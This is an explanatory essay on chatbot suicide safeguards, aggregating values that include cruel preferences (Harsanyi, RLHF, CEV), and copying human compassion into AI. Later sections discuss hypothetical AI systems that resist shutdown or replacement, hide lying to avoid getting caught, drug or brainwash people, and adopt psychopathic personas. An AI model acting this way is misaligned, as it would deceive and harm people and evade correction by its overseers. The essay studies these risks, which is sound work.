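Most of the published test results come from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related responses that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91% after the 2025 update. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than the older GPT-4o. Both models are now out of date.

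OpenAI deliberately tests ChatGPT on difficult prompts, so these figures don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. They also measure whether an answer follows the rules, not whether the person found help. OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It was working on that problem, and on recognising someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another.

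Outside assessments have been harsher. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report on failures in the alerts meant for parents. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing conversations they are supposed to read.

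Many AI companies face lawsuits from families who allege that chatbots led relatives to suicide or supported them in it. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a June 2026 lawsuit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations in the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

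Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, aged 29, after months of confiding in ChatGPT. It had recommended the 988 crisis line, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know how much danger she was in. Almost all the evidence about what she wanted, and how that changed from week to week, was in conversations that nobody who could help her had seen. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess the risk and get them care.

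### What the rules assume, and legal assisted dying

OpenAI has described its top priority as making sure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". The phrase suggests that the wish to die is temporary. This amounts to a strong prior that a suicidal person's forecast of their future is distorted, which is a good prior for most people in a crisis.

But the companies can justify their rules without that prior. A chatbot cannot examine anyone, usually knows only what the user types, and may be talking to a child. When a mistake could be fatal, it makes sense to withhold harmful information and direct the person to human help, even if there is a fair chance that the wish to die is settled. The chatbot shouldn't claim that every user secretly wants to live, since someone who is told they don't mean what they say may well stop talking.

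The rules fit legal assisted dying less well. Suppose the woman with cancer lives in Canada and asks a chatbot how to apply. OpenAI's values of faithfulness to intent and human agency favour a direct answer, while harm minimisation could lead a cautious model to give a crisis message. Anthropic's instructions also conflict, since her life is at risk but she is asking about something legal. Her case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle such cases.

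Canadian law leaves it to doctors and nurse practitioners who can examine her to decide whether her wish is settled, so the chatbot doesn't have to. It can explain who is eligible and how the assessment works, and ask whether her pain is under control and whether she has talked to her family. If she is frightened or alone that night, it can help her reach someone. If it gave her only a crisis number, it would be treating months of thought as though they were the father's first message.

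## Combining many people's values when a few want harm

An AI system whose choices affect a town has to combine the values of everyone in it, and a few of those people may want others to suffer. Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether to end public floggings. Ending them would be worth 1 unit of welfare to each of 97 people, who all run a small risk of being flogged. The other three love to watch people suffer and would lose 50 units each. The sum is 97 − 150 = −53, so a system that simply added up gains and losses would keep the floggings.

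A majority vote would end them by 97 to 3. But votes don't measure how much anyone cares, which is bad for people whose values are unusual and harmless. Suppose the town also has to decide whether to build a road through a valley where three of its people live as hermits. The road would save everyone else a few minutes a day, worth 1 unit each. The hermits want silence more than almost anything, and would lose 50 units each. The sum is −53 again, and this time it seems right not to build the road, but the hermits would lose the vote by 97 to 3.

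The town could instead cap each person's gain or loss at 10 units. Ending the floggings would then score 97 − 30 = +67, but the road would get the same score. The cap also stops working once enough people want harm. If ten people loved floggings, ending them would score 90 − 100 = −10.

Or the town could refuse to count any wish to see others suffer.

| Rule | Do the floggings end? | Does the road go through the valley? |
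|---|---|---|
| Add everything up | No (−53) | No (−53) |
| Take a majority vote | Yes (97 to 3) | Yes (97 to 3) |
| Count at most 10 units per person | Yes (+67) | Yes (+67) |
| Leave out wishes to see others suffer | Yes (+97) | No (−53) |

Only the last rule protects both the hermits and the people who risk a flogging, because it depends on what people want, as well as how many want it and how strongly. It works best if it excludes particular wishes rather than the people who hold them. If the town ignored everything the three people who favor flogging wanted, it would also ignore their views on where to put the hospital.

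### Leaving out the wish to hurt

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi argued that ethics should count people's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one. The man's informed preference is for the drug that works.

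Correcting people's mistakes will remove some cruel wishes, such as a man's wish for revenge on someone who never wronged him. But a man may know everything about floggings and still enjoy them. In a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi argued that society should also disregard clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however well informed they are. He reasoned that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one man can't require anyone to help him hurt another. The man remains a member of the moral community, and all his wishes count except the hostile ones.

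Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, applies this idea to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from human behaviour. Such a machine would learn a sadist's preferences as readily as anyone else's, and Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the unsolved problems. In lecture slides, Russell (2019) suggests giving no weight to "negative-altruism preferences", in which he includes sadism, pride and envy. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that if someone's faith requires killing you, your right to life always wins, and this limits how much weight any deeply held belief can have.

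Including pride and envy makes the exclusion much broader, because these are common. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. In one experiment, published in 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald found that nearly two-thirds of players paid to destroy some of the other players' money. The researchers had first given some players extra money, so resentment of unfairness may explain part of the result. Still, a rule that excluded every wish to see others do worse would probably remove something from most people's preferences.

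The main objection to Harsanyi's rule is that someone has to decide which preferences count. Suppose a woman wants the man who attacked her to go to prison. Her wish counts in full if she wants to protect other women, but not at all if she wants him to suffer, and she may not know how much each motive contributes. People who enjoy seeing others flogged will also learn to defend flogging as a deterrent to crime. And a government with the power to disqualify spiteful preferences could easily abuse it by labelling its critics' preferences as spiteful.

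A partial answer is to ask whether the person would be disappointed to learn that nobody had suffered. The hermits would be delighted if the town found an equally fast route that avoided their valley. The flogging enthusiasts would feel cheated if the whip turned out to be painless. Boxing fans are harder to classify, since many might enjoy a skilful fight just as much if nobody got hurt, and some would not. The test still requires an honest judge, but the judge now has something definite to look for. Refusing to exclude any values is also a decision to count a sadist's lost pleasure in the same way as a victim's pain.

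### What averaging does in training

AI companies already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots, mostly by a cruder method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

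The reward model usually gives each answer one score for everybody. Suppose 90 raters slightly prefer answer A and 10 strongly prefer answer B. The comparisons record only that A wins 90% of the time. In the standard model, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2, whether the 10 found A deeply offensive or chose B on a whim.

Training can then make the minority's answer almost disappear. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, the odds of A against B afterwards are

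9^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. When β is 1, the odds are 9 to 1, which matches the raters. When β is 0.2, they are about 59,000 to 1. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this "preference collapse". Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that the standard methods can settle on answers that serve people much worse on average than the best ones available. The comparisons record who prefers what but not how much it matters to them.

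So human feedback works more like the town's majority vote than like its sum. It gives little weight to a few raters who want to see people hurt, and equally little to the hermits. One alternative is to group people with similar values and learn a separate set of values for each group, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This preserves the hermits' values, but it also preserves those of any group that wants harm, and somebody must then decide what to do about that group.

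A company could also apply something like Harsanyi's rule to the ratings themselves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that AI systems could pick up spite from human preferences, and suggests filtering out feedback that might encourage it. According to the paper, a less spiteful system might be easier for others to exploit, but this doesn't outweigh the benefit.

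### What people would want after reflection

Another approach is to combine the values people would have after ideal reflection instead of the ones they have now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also argued that all humans share the same basic psychology, proposed this as a goal for a very advanced AI system and called it coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same things.

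Extrapolating someone's wishes can be simple. If a friend asks for orange juice and it has run out, you can bring her lemonade because you know she would want that instead. Working out what she would want after years of argument and self-examination is much harder. These improved conditions resemble those in Lewis's theory of value, but Lewis was defining value, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people who disagree about value could accept in advance. Alice can't expect Bob to accept an AI system that serves only Alice, but both might accept one that serves everyone on the same terms.

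The system would act only where people would agree on reflection. Nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be turned into paperclips, so it would prevent that. They might never agree about pizza toppings, so it would not interfere with those. If nearly everyone would, on reflection, want to live and want those they love to live, the system would protect lives without being explicitly programmed to. The proposal therefore depends on claims about what nearly everyone would value on reflection, rather than what they value now. According to Arbital, it is unlikely that everyone's moral questions are fundamentally the same, so some disagreements would remain.

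With luck, the three enthusiasts would, on reflection, become ashamed of enjoying the floggings. If they didn't, the result would depend on how the system handled disagreement. Arbital explains that a few people with strong wishes can outweigh many with weak ones under CEV, so it is not necessarily a majority vote. Its example is an animal rights activist, who needn't seize control of the system to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted.

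That reasoning would save the hermits' valley, but it would also help anyone who felt strongly about hurting others, for the same reason that the three enthusiasts won the original sum. A rule based only on the strength of wishes doesn't distinguish the activist's wish, which is harmless to other people, from the enthusiasts' wish, which isn't.

### Bargaining with people who want others hurt

One version of CEV would settle disagreements by negotiation. It adapts an imaginary parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each person has a delegate who represents what they would want after reflection, and the delegates bargain and vote over what the system should do. They must bargain as though a lottery would decide the vote, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning, although no lottery takes place.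 This gives even a small group something to bargain with, which prevents a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this gives great influence to people who want others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. The argument goes like this, with invented numbers:

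1. The other 99% all want a free and happy future, worth +1 to each of them. The fanatics' maximum punishment would be worth −10,000 to each of them.
2. If everyone votes for what they most want, the imaginary lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01 to each person in the majority.
3. The fanatics offer to support a lesser punishment, worth −50 to each heretic. They would rather be sure of this than have a 1% chance of the maximum.
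4. For the heretics, −50 is better than −99.01, so their delegates agree and almost everyone votes for the lesser punishment.

The system then punishes 99% of humanity, although none of them wanted it. The fanatics get their way because it is much easier to make a life terrible than to make it equally good, so a small chance of the worst outcome outweighs a large chance of the best one. This happens even though the fanatics aren't bluffing and every delegate has represented their people perfectly.

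In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and gave a simpler version. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The imaginary lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the others, slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining should not start from such a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV. He also said that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't have been trying to build it anyway.

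A cap on how bad any outcome can count would weaken the threat. If no loss could count for more than 10, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89 to the majority, who would then refuse any punishment. But a cap that low would also make a century of torture count as no worse than many smaller losses, and it would hurt the hermits as before. Replacing the lottery with majority rule would also avoid the fanatics' threat, but Cederborg points out that a solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything to everyone else.

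Cederborg proposes giving people a say over wishes that are about them. The system would count a preference about a person only if it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. It would exclude the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before the bargaining began, so they would have nothing to threaten anyone with. In the town, it would also exclude the wish to watch floggings, but it would keep the hermits' wish for a quiet valley. It would count boxing fans' wish to watch fights if the boxers approved.

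This improves on Harsanyi's rule in one important way, because the person who could be hurt makes most of the decisions and no official has to diagnose malice. But someone must still decide which wishes are "about" Steve and which show concern for him. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that burning Steve will save his soul. If Steve is a murderer, he probably won't approve of anyone's wish to lock him up, so the system could count that wish only by treating it as a wish about the safety of his potential victims.

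### Whether nearly anyone's reflected values would be decent

The fanatics in Cederborg's example still want to punish heretics after ideal reflection. If no real person would still want this, the bargaining problem would be much less serious. A dispute in 2026 was about how many such people there are. It began with an essay about what would happen if an AI system served the reflected wishes of one powerful person. Strictly, that would be extrapolated volition without the "coherent" part, which is mainly about combining different people's wishes.

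Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that even most people we think of as evil would choose a world full of flourishing people if they had godlike power, all the facts and time to reflect. Habryka gave several reasons:

- Much of what dictators do, such as crushing rivals and faking elections, is a means of staying in power. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no need to do it.
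- Dictators have friends and people they love, and they share most of their everyday wishes with everyone else.
- Hatred usually has particular targets. A ruler who tortured thousands of enemies for ever would be doing something terrible, but to fill the universe with suffering he would have to create new people to torture. Few people would want to do that.
- People tend to exaggerate how wicked their enemies are.

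Habryka claimed that the values a bad human being would hold after reflection would probably produce a better future than an empty universe, or one that served the values of a random animal or a current chatbot. Habryka did not claim that all minds would agree if they thought for long enough. In the comments, Habryka put the chance that Putin wants torture for its own sake at about 3%, and doubted that anyone lacks all concern for other people. This last claim is stronger than the other-regarding claim, which allows for some people who care about nobody. The evidence on psychopathy neither identifies such people nor rules them out.

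Critics first raised sadism, objecting that some people enjoy power over others and cruelty to outsiders, and that a painless imitation of a victim might not satisfy them. One commenter thought that people who enjoy torture would find as much beauty and variety in new kinds of cruelty as others find in art. If so, they would want more of it as their power grew, not just a small private supply. Habryka agreed that this would be a harder case but thought such people were extremely rare.

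Hatred may be less limited than Habryka supposed. A man who hates Bob obsessively might torture him forever and still feel that Bob was not suffering enough. He might then make copies of Bob because nothing so far had relieved his anger, rather than because of any theory about whether copies are the same person. Habryka replied that this sounds like a compulsion most people would be glad to lose once they had thought about it.

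But the man may realise that calm reflection would lead him to forgive Bob, and avoid it for that reason. This is an example of value lock-in, in which someone uses his new powers to make his present values permanent. The order in which he gains those powers could matter a lot. A bigot might stop hating people if he learned that they had done him no harm, but if he gained full control over his own mind first, he might make the hatred permanent before learning this. Habryka found such lock-in unlikely for a ruler who wanted to become more intelligent and had centuries to do it. Critics answered that the ruler could become much more intelligent without ever questioning what he wanted.

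Another commenter worried more about indifference than sadism. Most people already care little about the suffering of strangers and animals, and a ruler might keep that attitude while becoming far more powerful. Habryka answered that nobody would bother to create many beings they didn't care about, and that the most efficient way to make meat wouldn't involve an animal that could suffer. That seems plausible for meat, but a ruler who loved wild nature could fill planets with suffering animals without wishing them harm.

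Part of the disagreement is moral. One critic would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person suffered the worst possible torture, whereas Habryka thinks enough happy lives could outweigh that suffering. Even if they agreed completely about human psychology, they could still disagree about whether to risk such suffering.

The main empirical question is how many people would still want others to suffer, for its own sake, after learning the relevant facts, feeling completely safe and thinking for a very long time. Nobody can measure this directly, and guesses in the wider argument ran from about 1% of people to as many as half.

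The closest evidence is a survey of 1,084 people reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Its strictest measure counted people who agreed that if there is no hell, people should create one to make the wicked suffer terribly forever. They also had to answer "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

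These figures are alarming, and requiring three consistent answers makes careless answering a less likely explanation. But a few survey answers don't show that someone holds a settled value, let alone one they have reflected on. Many of these people may never have tried to imagine a thousand years of unbearable pain, much less an eternity of it. Some may want hell to exist only because they think God wants it, and could stop wanting it if they lost that belief. Others may think a just world needs a hell, and could still want one after losing their faith. These answers also don't count against the claim that nearly everyone values some other people's lives, since a man who wants hell for evil people may be devoted to his family. But that claim can be true and still be far too weak to guarantee a decent future.

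People's behaviour when their circumstances change gives conflicting hints about how reflection would affect them. Habryka notes that many people who join fanatical movements mellow or leave once the people around them stop supporting those views, but a commenter observed that some dictators, such as Stalin, became more brutal as fewer people could stop them. Neither pattern is conclusive, because people who leave a movement may be conforming to new friends, and Stalin was probably never free of the fear of rivals. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could, while others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Researchers could at least ask such people which they would choose. They could also question people who want a hell before and after several weeks of discussion, to see how many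 change their minds.

How much the answer matters depends on how a system combines people's values. Suppose that, after reflecting, 3% of people would still want others to suffer. A system that served one person chosen at random would have a 3% chance of serving one of them. Under a majority vote, they would be outvoted, though the hermits might be too. If the system's delegates bargained starting from an imaginary lottery, about 240 million of the world's 8 billion people could make threats, and the decent values of the other 97% wouldn't help much.

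## Copying human concern into machines

Engineers could try to give machines what nearly all people have in common, instead of combining what 8 billion people want. If almost everyone has some concern for others, whatever produces that concern in people might serve as a model for a machine's values. The few people who lack that concern would then be useful evidence of how a mind works without it.

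### Mammals and survival

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into what people share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of culture add. For the mammalian part, they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

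Sarma and Hay offer these systems as a starting point for value learning. Their example is a household robot that knows a family's dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose the children are three times as likely to stroke the dog if it is a pet as if it is livestock. If the robot starts with even odds, it needs to see them stroke the dog five times to be 99% sure that it is a pet. If the robot starts out 90% sure, because it knows that mammals form attachments, it needs to see this only three times.

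This is a good reason to use mammalian psychology for predicting people. But Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI system built around "a core mammalian goal structure", which would make the seven systems part of the machine's own goals. A machine has to model rage to predict what a jealous husband will do, but it would be safer if rage were not one of its own motives. Care is more promising, though mammals direct it mainly at their own young. Fear seems to conflict with Stuart Russell's principle, which Sarma and Hay quote, that a machine should have "no innate desire to protect itself".

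Hou and Green start from what humanity needs to continue existing. Their list of values begins with survival, followed by sustaining future generations, society, education and truth. They defend each value by imagining that people chose its opposite. If people sought extinction or stopped teaching their children, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Hou and Green call this absurd, but someone who wanted all suffering to end could accept a world without people without contradicting himself.

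The five values apply to groups, so neither a childless hermit nor a soldier who dies for others is an exception to them. But for the same reason, the values give individuals little protection. A society can keep slaves and still survive for centuries and educate its children. Hou and Green say that developers must turn the values into more specific principles before training a model on them, and most of the protection for individuals would have to come from those principles.

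### Defining human values by what people share

Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have as a social species. He offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. On his account, these shared preferences rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. They rank nearly any future with people in it above one in which AI has killed everyone, but don't determine how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion. An AI system could use any complete ranking consistent with this partial one.

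This suits a claim about nearly all people because it requires agreement only on basics. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible but untested stories. He also accepts that some evolved tastes, such as the love of sugar, now do harm, and that in such cases an AI system would have to work out something like what people would want on reflection.

Dearnaley leaves open what to do if 96–98% of people turned out to share these values genetically and the other 2–4%, or 160 to 320 million people, carried different gene variants. Defining "human values" as only what everyone shares would exclude compassion if even a small minority lacked it. Defining them as what the majority shares would keep compassion but also exclude harmless inherited differences, such as a strong liking for solitude.

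Dearnaley does allow for conditional values, such as caring more about social cohesion if one grew up in danger. A similar condition could cover solitude, so that people get as much or as little company as they want. But no such condition helps with someone who doesn't care whether others live, because the system still has to decide how to treat those others. It would need a rule for disregarding some values, which evolutionary psychology can't supply because it describes indifferent people as impartially as it describes everyone else.

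A critic also objected that evolved concern is tribal and that valuing everybody is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe. The critic answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's advice is sensible, but it comes from reasoning about shared danger, so a group that could safely do without everyone else would have less reason to follow it.

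*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the critic's history. It attributes much of the decline of slavery to the Christian belief that God made all people equal, and suggests that people might not have come to value everyone if their culture had developed differently. If so, a machine that copied only evolved concern might copy its limits too. Dale and Saad point out that technical proposals often assume AI systems should follow human preferences.

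### Byrnes's argument from sociopaths

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes studies what would happen if people built machines that learn in the way human brains do. He uses "sociopath" much as psychologists use "psychopath", and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain combines general learning algorithms with innate drives, which reward some outcomes and punish others.
2. High-functioning sociopaths are competent people who lack ordinary compassion.
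3. So a mind can be generally intelligent without compassion.
4. Compassion comes from particular innate drives, so programmers who copied only the learning algorithms would leave it out.
5. Leaving it out is easier than putting it in, and nobody yet knows how to put it in. So brain-like machines will lack compassion unless someone works out how to build it and persuades developers to use it.

The second step of Byrnes's argument needs only a few people who are both cold and capable, and such people probably exist. Kennett and Maibom argued that psychopaths reason badly about their own ends, and if one fault caused both the bad reasoning and the coldness, a machine that reasoned well might also tend to care. But bad reasoning and coldness don't always occur together. Cold, capable people are good evidence that intelligence can survive a large loss of compassion, but the argument needs a mind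 with no social instincts at all, which is an extrapolation. Byrnes himself thinks that high-functioning sociopaths have some social instincts, though very different ones from other people's, and no study has identified anybody who values no one.

The fourth step would fail if compassion came automatically from understanding other people. Psychopathy counts against that, since many people who have it can tell what others feel without being moved. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests why understanding and feeling usually go together in humans. Our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and they came to feel some of what they imagined, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. A machine without nerves has to learn about pain without drawing on its own, so it has no obvious reason to wince. Yudkowsky and Soares present this explanation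 of human evolution as a guess, but it is a reasonable one.

Sociopaths show at most that a mind can lack compassion. Byrnes goes further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) and argues that machines will lack it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An AI system that founds a company and runs it well for years can't be choosing its actions at random. It must either search for actions that achieve its goals or imitate what skilled people do. Byrnes thinks that searching makes a system ruthless by default. If told to make people happy, it may find that drugging them by force is the surest way, and if told that lying is bad, it may learn to avoid getting caught.

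Today's language models learn largely by imitating human text, and Byrnes agrees that imitation doesn't make them ruthless, because most people aren't. But he argues that imitation can't take models far beyond what people already know, so developers who want superintelligence will turn to methods that select for results, and the decency that models learned from people will fade.

One commenter objected that people also pursue results when they invent things, yet their social instincts restrain them. A model that imitated people well enough might acquire this restraint along with their inventiveness. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a man before and after he spends a month learning a new branch of mathematics, but not how he changes during that month. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the limits of imitation, his worry still applies, because developers already train language models to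 achieve results as well as to imitate text, and this training could weaken the concern for others that the models learned from people.

Human text also contains plenty of cruelty. USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026) describes how Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, asked chatbots to take on psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative personalities. They did so readily, and often became darker than she had asked. When she prompted them to be unusually kind, they became merely neutral. These chatbots may behave well the rest of the time, but they have evidently learned to imitate both ordinary people and exceptions such as psychopaths.

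### Choosing which drives to copy

If compassion has to be built in, programmers can choose which parts of human nature to include. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four drives and would copy two of them.

| Drive | What a person finds rewarding | Would Byrnes copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend feels good | Yes |
| Approval | A friend thinks well of him | Yes |
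| Schadenfreude | An enemy suffers | No |
| Provocation | An enemy is annoyed with him | No |

A machine without the last two drives would lack the avenger's motive, which many otherwise loving people have, and in this respect it could be better than a typical human. But sympathy on its own is dangerous, because a powerful machine that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that approval would counteract this, because in people it develops into pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what others want.

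To sympathise with people, a machine must also be able to recognise them. Byrnes thinks that people recognise one another partly by innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving. A machine with a poor substitute for these responses might care about teddy bears, or care as little about people as people do about bacteria. Human sympathy is a doubtful model, because people often avoid thinking about someone whose suffering would upset them, and a machine that copied it too closely could learn to do the same.

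The desire for approval may make people behave well only toward those of roughly equal power. A man who wants his neighbours' good opinion has to treat them decently, because they might find out if he doesn't. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash everyone into admiring it. But Byrnes notes that people can be proud of how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. He concludes that this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if programmers set it up correctly. He also warns that a machine would probably learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

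### Artificial affective empathy

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues propose giving machines a form of affective empathy. They argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings or to act sympathetically, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, told USC Dornsife that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In an earlier paper, he and Kingson Man suggested giving a machine internal variables that represent its own health and that it would act to keep in balance.

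Man later tested a simple form of the idea in simulation, in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). One agent has food, and its partner can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. It learns to reduce its total distress,

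D = D_own + w × D_partner,

where an agent's distress is about 3.0 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Without coupling, *w* is 0 and the partner's distress doesn't count. With coupling, *w* is 0.5.

Suppose the first agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing food lowers the partner's distress by 2.94, which counts as a gain of 1.47 for a coupled agent. The first agent then goes without food for a step and has a 10% chance of losing energy, an expected loss of 0.29. Sharing is therefore a net gain for a coupled agent but only a loss for an uncoupled one.

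Trained agents that could see their partner's energy but weren't coupled to it rarely shared. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive, and those that could also see the partner's energy were more likely to share when it was low. In a harder version, the agent had to carry food to its partner and work out the partner's energy from its outward expressions. Pairs survived about 350 steps when the agent could only read its partner's state, and up to about 2,800 when its own distress was also coupled to its partner's.

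Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found much the same with a different kind of agent, one that plans ahead by predicting its own internal state. Coupled agents fetched food and carried it to their partners. They stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or scrambled the information about the partner. Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue when the agents used up energy faster. Sanyal explicitly does not claim that the agents feel empathy.

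As expected, coupled agents help, since their partner's distress counts as their own. The uncoupled agents are more interesting because they show a simple version of psychopathy as it is usually described. They can detect another's need, but it gives them no motive to act.

Coupling a machine to people would be much harder. Yoshida and Man's agent learned to read its partner by studying its own expressions. This worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, which people and machines don't. A machine that felt better whenever people looked happy might also find it easier to change their expressions than to solve their problems.

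### Whether a machine should want to survive

Even if nearly everyone values both their own life and the lives of others, only the concern for others is worth copying into machines. Even an imperfect copy of it would give a machine a reason to protect people, while a machine that copied people's concern for their own lives might resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Dearnaley gives the example of a sentence most people would accept, that all humans have a right not to be killed, "especially in my own case". He wants an AI system to keep the first part and drop the second. This will be difficult for language models, because nearly everyone whose writing they learn from wanted to live. Dearnaley thinks an aligned machine should value its own well-being only for the sake of people. Such a machine would resemble a monk who had reached the Buddhist ideal and wouldn't be sorry to die. When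 it comes to valuing one's own life, the exceptions are a better model for machines than ordinary people are.

Leaving out self-preservation may not be enough, because a machine can't do its job while it is switched off. A nursing robot whose only goal was its patients' welfare could still resist being replaced if it predicted that the new model would treat them worse. Another of Russell's principles, that a machine should be uncertain what people want, helps here. Unlike a robot that is sure of its own judgement, such a machine has a reason to give way, because it can take people's decision to switch it off as evidence that it has made a mistake.

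Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, take the opposite view, that care grows out of being vulnerable and mortal. They start from Spinoza's idea that everything strives to persist. An agent that can suffer irreversible damage has to keep its future options open, and other agents can widen or narrow those options. They argue that, over a long enough period, the agent benefits from keeping others alive and able to act. It may also come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. They hope the same vulnerability would make it wary of drastic, irreversible steps.

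They acknowledge that such a machine might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more willing to accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But people with psychopathy are as vulnerable and mortal as anyone else, so vulnerability can't be enough to produce care. Care that depends on what others contribute to one's own survival is also only instrumental, like the slave owner's care for his slaves. A machine that no longer needed people would have no such reason to keep them alive.

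Yoshida and Man's experiments also fit this view less well than Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest. In one version, both agents could move around, and each sometimes became too weak to move until the other fed it. Although they were vulnerable and depended on each other, they learned to help only when they were coupled. Longer training or better planning might have taught uncoupled agents to help too.

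The equation for distress suggests that a machine could have one kind of concern without the other. If the agent's own distress had no weight in the equation, it would care only about its partner, though it would still have to eat sometimes to have the energy to help. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent. A defender of vulnerability could reply that a machine must know distress from its own case before it can recognise it in others, as their agent did when it learned to read expressions. Even if that is right, the machine wouldn't have to mind being switched off, just as people who hate pain are usually happy to fall asleep.
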